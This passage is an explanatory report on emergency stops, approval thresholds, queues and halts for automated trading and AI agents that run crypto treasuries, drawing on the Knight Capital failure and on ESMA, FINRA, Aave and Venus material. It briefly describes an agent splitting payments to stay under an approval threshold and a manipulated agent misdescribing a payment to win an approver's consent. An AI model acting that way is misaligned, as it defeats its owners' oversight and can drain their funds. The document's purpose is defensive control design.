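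In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a setting that had previously switched on Power Peg. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of small orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them.

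These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Closing them cost Knight about 7% of their value. If the growth had been steady and the cost proportional, an earlier stop would have had roughly these results:

| Time until the stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
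| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions accumulated. At the average rate, the positions passed it in less than a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

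The router also did not check the orders it sent against those it received. Power Peg would have stopped almost immediately if the router had blocked any small order that took a customer's total above the number of shares the customer had ordered. Knight did limit prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

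Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the failure. From 8:01 that morning, about 90 minutes before trading opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. They had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the technology team tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

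The market access rule had already applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. The staff had not considered what would happen if the router failed. A treasury owner can make the same mistake by testing each limit without looking for failures that no limit covers.

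### Guidance on AI in trading

Knight's software followed fixed instructions, but regulators now apply similar controls to learned systems. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) notes that RTS 6 covers trading algorithms that use AI, although it does not specifically mention AI. The briefing, which is not binding, warns that many small recalibrations of a model can add up to a large, untested change. It advises firms to consider retesting after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component.

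ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override on their own, from soft blocks, which warn them that an order is close to a limit. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. When an algorithm splits the order, the firm should check the running total against the size of the original order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

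Human approval does not exempt a firm from these rules. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even when a trader authorises each order, because an algorithm has still chosen the order's price, size or timing.

Guidance in the United States is less specific. In *GenAI*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, suggests that firms using AI agents consider where to require human oversight, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. Neither document sets a threshold above which a person must approve an agent's action.

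### Queues that allow cancellation

A queue delays an action so that the owner can cancel it before it takes effect. The agent submits a transaction to a contract, which records the transaction's exact contents and blocks execution until a waiting period has passed.

If the agent can queue losses at a rate of q, and each action waits for a time D, the loss from queued actions before a stop is at most

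q × max(0, t₁ + t₂ − D)

as long as the stop also cancels everything still waiting. Suppose payments above 500 USDC wait for 24 hours, and the agent can queue at most 20,000 USDC in any 24 hours. An owner who notices and responds within twelve hours loses none of the queued money. An owner who takes three days can lose 40,000 USDC, because everything queued in the first two days has already left. The waiting period should therefore cover the longest time that the owner might be unavailable, including weekends and holidays.

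A queue of this kind executes everything that nobody cancels. Under Venus's *Risk Stewards* proposal, by contrast, a delayed parameter change takes effect only if an approved person executes it after the delay. An approved person can also reject the change during the delay. The change expires if nobody executes it within 48 hours of the recommendation's publication, so inaction by reviewers blocks useful changes as well as harmful ones.

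The expiry date matters because conditions may change while an action waits. A swap with a fixed minimum price might be sensible when the agent proposes it and a bad trade a day later. Queues suit supplier payments, withdrawals and changes to limits better than they suit trading.

### Human approval above a threshold

An approval threshold lets small actions go ahead automatically and requires a person's consent for larger ones. The component that signs or executes the transaction has to enforce the threshold, because an attacker who controls the agent could remove a confirmation step in the agent's own software. At Fireblocks, the signer sends a request to the approver's phone and signs only if they agree.

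An agent can avoid an approval threshold on single payments by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, so the threshold should apply to a running total. For example, once the agent has spent 1,000 USDC in a day without approval, every further payment that day would need approval.

The approver also needs accurate information. If the request shows only the agent's description, such as "monthly hosting fee", a manipulated agent can get consent for a payment to an attacker. Separate software should extract the recipient, token and amount from the transaction itself and compare them with the invoice. It should also warn the approver if the transaction includes a token approval.

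Even careful approvers make mistakes, and an agent can try many times. If a reviewer catches a fraction c of harmful requests, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − cⁿ

If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, an agent that makes twenty of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. If the system suspends the agent the first time the reviewer refuses one, that chance falls to 5%. Approved payments still need a hard cap, because one mistaken approval could otherwise empty the account.

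In the Knight case, people signed compliance documents without noticing errors in them. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification that the market access rule required. The certification was supposed to state that the controls complied with the rule, but it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight met the rule. One case cannot show how often approvers overlook errors, and this one involved annual documents, not payment requests.

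An owner can measure how often approvers miss bad requests by adding harmless test requests that a careful approver should refuse. If approvers refuse all of 100 independent tests, their true miss rate could still be about 3%, by the same calculation as for tests of an agent. Approvers may also become less careful as the number of requests grows. At 50 requests a day and two minutes each, one approver would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day checking payments. Raising the approval threshold reduces this work but lets the agent spend more without review.

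ESMA suggests making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by requiring the trader to re-enter the order's details. The same technique could help with payments, because an approver who has to type the amount and choose the supplier from a separate list is more likely to notice an error than one who only presses "approve".

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt removes most of the response time from the formula. For example, a contract might suspend the agent after five failed transactions in an hour or losses of 500 USDC in a day. Only a person should then be able to restart it.

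Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after unusually large price movements. All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, except late in the trading day. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and to limit how many orders each member sends per second. A pause gives traders time to correct mistakes, but it does not guarantee better prices when trading resumes.

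Blockchain exchanges are harder to pause together. A pool can stop its own swaps, but anyone can keep trading the same token in other pools. If the halted pool supplies a reference price, that price becomes stale and can cause errors in other contracts' value checks.

False alarms can make automatic halts expensive. If a monitor checks the treasury once a minute and wrongly reports a problem in one check out of 10,000, it will stop the agent about once a week. An attacker who knows the trigger may also cause a halt deliberately, perhaps just before the agent has to repay a loan. Requiring two independent signals reduces false alarms but can delay the response to a real problem.

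### Who can stop a smart contract

Many smart contracts have a pause function. The contract stores whether it is paused, and other functions check this value before they run. Whoever holds the pause role can change this value with one transaction.

A pause affects only the functions that check for it. If the treasury's smart account pauses its payment function, existing token approvals still work. A pause also cannot reverse completed transfers, stop other contracts or protect funds on another blockchain. It takes effect only when the network processes the pause transaction. An attacker who sees that transaction in the public queue may try to withdraw funds first, so whoever triggers the pause should submit it privately if possible.

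Aave has two levels of emergency stop for tokens in its lending pools. A freeze blocks new deposits and loans but lets people withdraw and repay. A pause also blocks withdrawals, repayments and liquidations. A freeze is often enough when the danger comes from new borrowing, but a pause may be necessary if an attacker can exploit withdrawals.

The Aave Protocol Guardian, a group of seven people elected by Aave's community, can pause markets and freeze individual tokens if four of them sign. In 2026, while responding to an incident involving the token rsETH, Aave needed to pause one group of tokens in Umbrella, a part of Aave where people lock up tokens to cover losses in the lending pools. The Guardian did not have this power over Umbrella, so the pause required a full vote of token holders.

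In *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*, LlamaRisk proposed giving the Guardian this power. The original plan for Umbrella had assigned it to the Guardian, but the deployed contracts gave it to the token holders' governance system. This kind of error can stay hidden until an emergency, so owners should test who can trigger a stop before they need one. It is unclear whether this change or the shorter delays in the same proposal passed.

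Token holders would keep control of Umbrella's other settings. The Guardian would gain the power to both start and end pauses, because Umbrella's contract gives both powers to the same role. LlamaRisk argues this is useful because the group could quickly reverse a precautionary pause. But four compromised signers could also end a pause while an attack continued.

The number of required signatures affects both speed and security. Suppose each of seven signers has a 70% chance of responding within an hour and a 5% chance of losing their key to an attacker over several years, all independently. The results would be:

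| Signatures needed | Chance of a stop within an hour | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 99.98% | 30% |
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 0.02% |

A contract can combine these advantages by letting one signer start a short pause and requiring four to extend or end it. Aave could not do this in Umbrella without changing the contract, because the same role controls both starting and ending a pause. Signers are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since they may all be asleep, use the same faulty wallet software or attend the same conference.

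### Harm from the stop itself

An emergency stop can harm users who have done nothing wrong. If a lending pool blocks withdrawals, a depositor who needs the money to pay wages cannot get it. If the pool blocks repayments but keeps charging interest, borrowers cannot stop their debts from growing. Prices may also keep moving during the pause, and many borrowers may face liquidation as soon as it ends. A short grace period for repayment before liquidations resume would help them, but the pool may lose money if their collateral keeps falling in value.

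Stopping an agent can also make its positions riskier. Suppose the agent buys 10,000 USDC worth of a token and plans to offset the risk by shorting the same amount on another exchange. If it is stopped between the two trades, a 15% fall in the token's price costs the treasury 1,500 USDC. RTS 6 addresses a similar problem by requiring firms to have other ways of managing their outstanding orders and positions when a trading system is unavailable. The owner might hand control of the treasury's positions to a separate program that can only close them or repay loans.

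Whoever holds the key to an emergency stop gains power over everyone who depends on the system. They could threaten to block withdrawals unless users pay, or bet on a fall in the price of the protocol's token before announcing a pause. Dividing the key among several people reduces this risk. An automatic expiry, such as seven days unless token holders vote for an extension, limits how long one group can keep funds locked. But an attacker then also knows when the contract will reopen, so developers have to repair the fault before that date or win a vote to extend the pause.

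### Longer delays for riskier actions

A delay that protects the treasury from a mistaken transaction can also hold up one it urgently needs. Suppose the treasury owes 7,600 USDC against collateral worth 10,000 USDC, with a liquidation threshold of 80%. If the collateral falls by 6%, the permitted debt drops to 7,520 USDC and anyone may liquidate the loan. Repaying 1,000 USDC beforehand would let the collateral fall by up to 17.5% without liquidation, but a repayment held in a 24-hour queue could arrive too late.

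The owner can reduce this conflict by letting actions that lower risk take effect immediately and delaying those that raise it:

| Immediate | After 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Lower a spending cap | Raise a spending cap |
| Remove a supplier | Add a supplier |
| Cancel a token approval or session key | Grant a token approval or session key |
| Repay a loan from a reserved fund | Take out a loan |

Mistakes in the two columns usually have different consequences. If the agent wrongly lowers a cap, legitimate payments may fail until someone restores it, but if it wrongly raises the cap, money may be lost before anyone notices.

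The Venus proposal delays both large increases and large cuts. A 60% cut to a borrowing cap would wait six hours, even though it reduces the protocol's exposure. Venus would leave urgent cuts to its Guardian, a separate emergency group. This keeps the automated system simple, but urgent cuts then depend on how quickly people can act.

Some actions lower one risk and raise another. Repaying a loan reduces the chance of liquidation, but it could use up cash that the treasury needs for wages. Selling a volatile token usually reduces risk, but not if the token offsets losses elsewhere in the portfolio.

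A contract can handle these cases by checking several measures of risk. If ρᵢ is one such measure, s the current state and s′ the state after the action, the contract allows the action immediately only if

ρᵢ(s′) ≤ ρᵢ(s) for every i

For the treasury, the measures might be the ratio of debt to collateral, the shortfall against the cash needed for wages, and the total that other addresses may withdraw. A repayment passes if it leaves enough cash for wages; otherwise it has to wait or get approval. The test misses any risk the owner did not list, and it needs accurate prices to compare debts with collateral.
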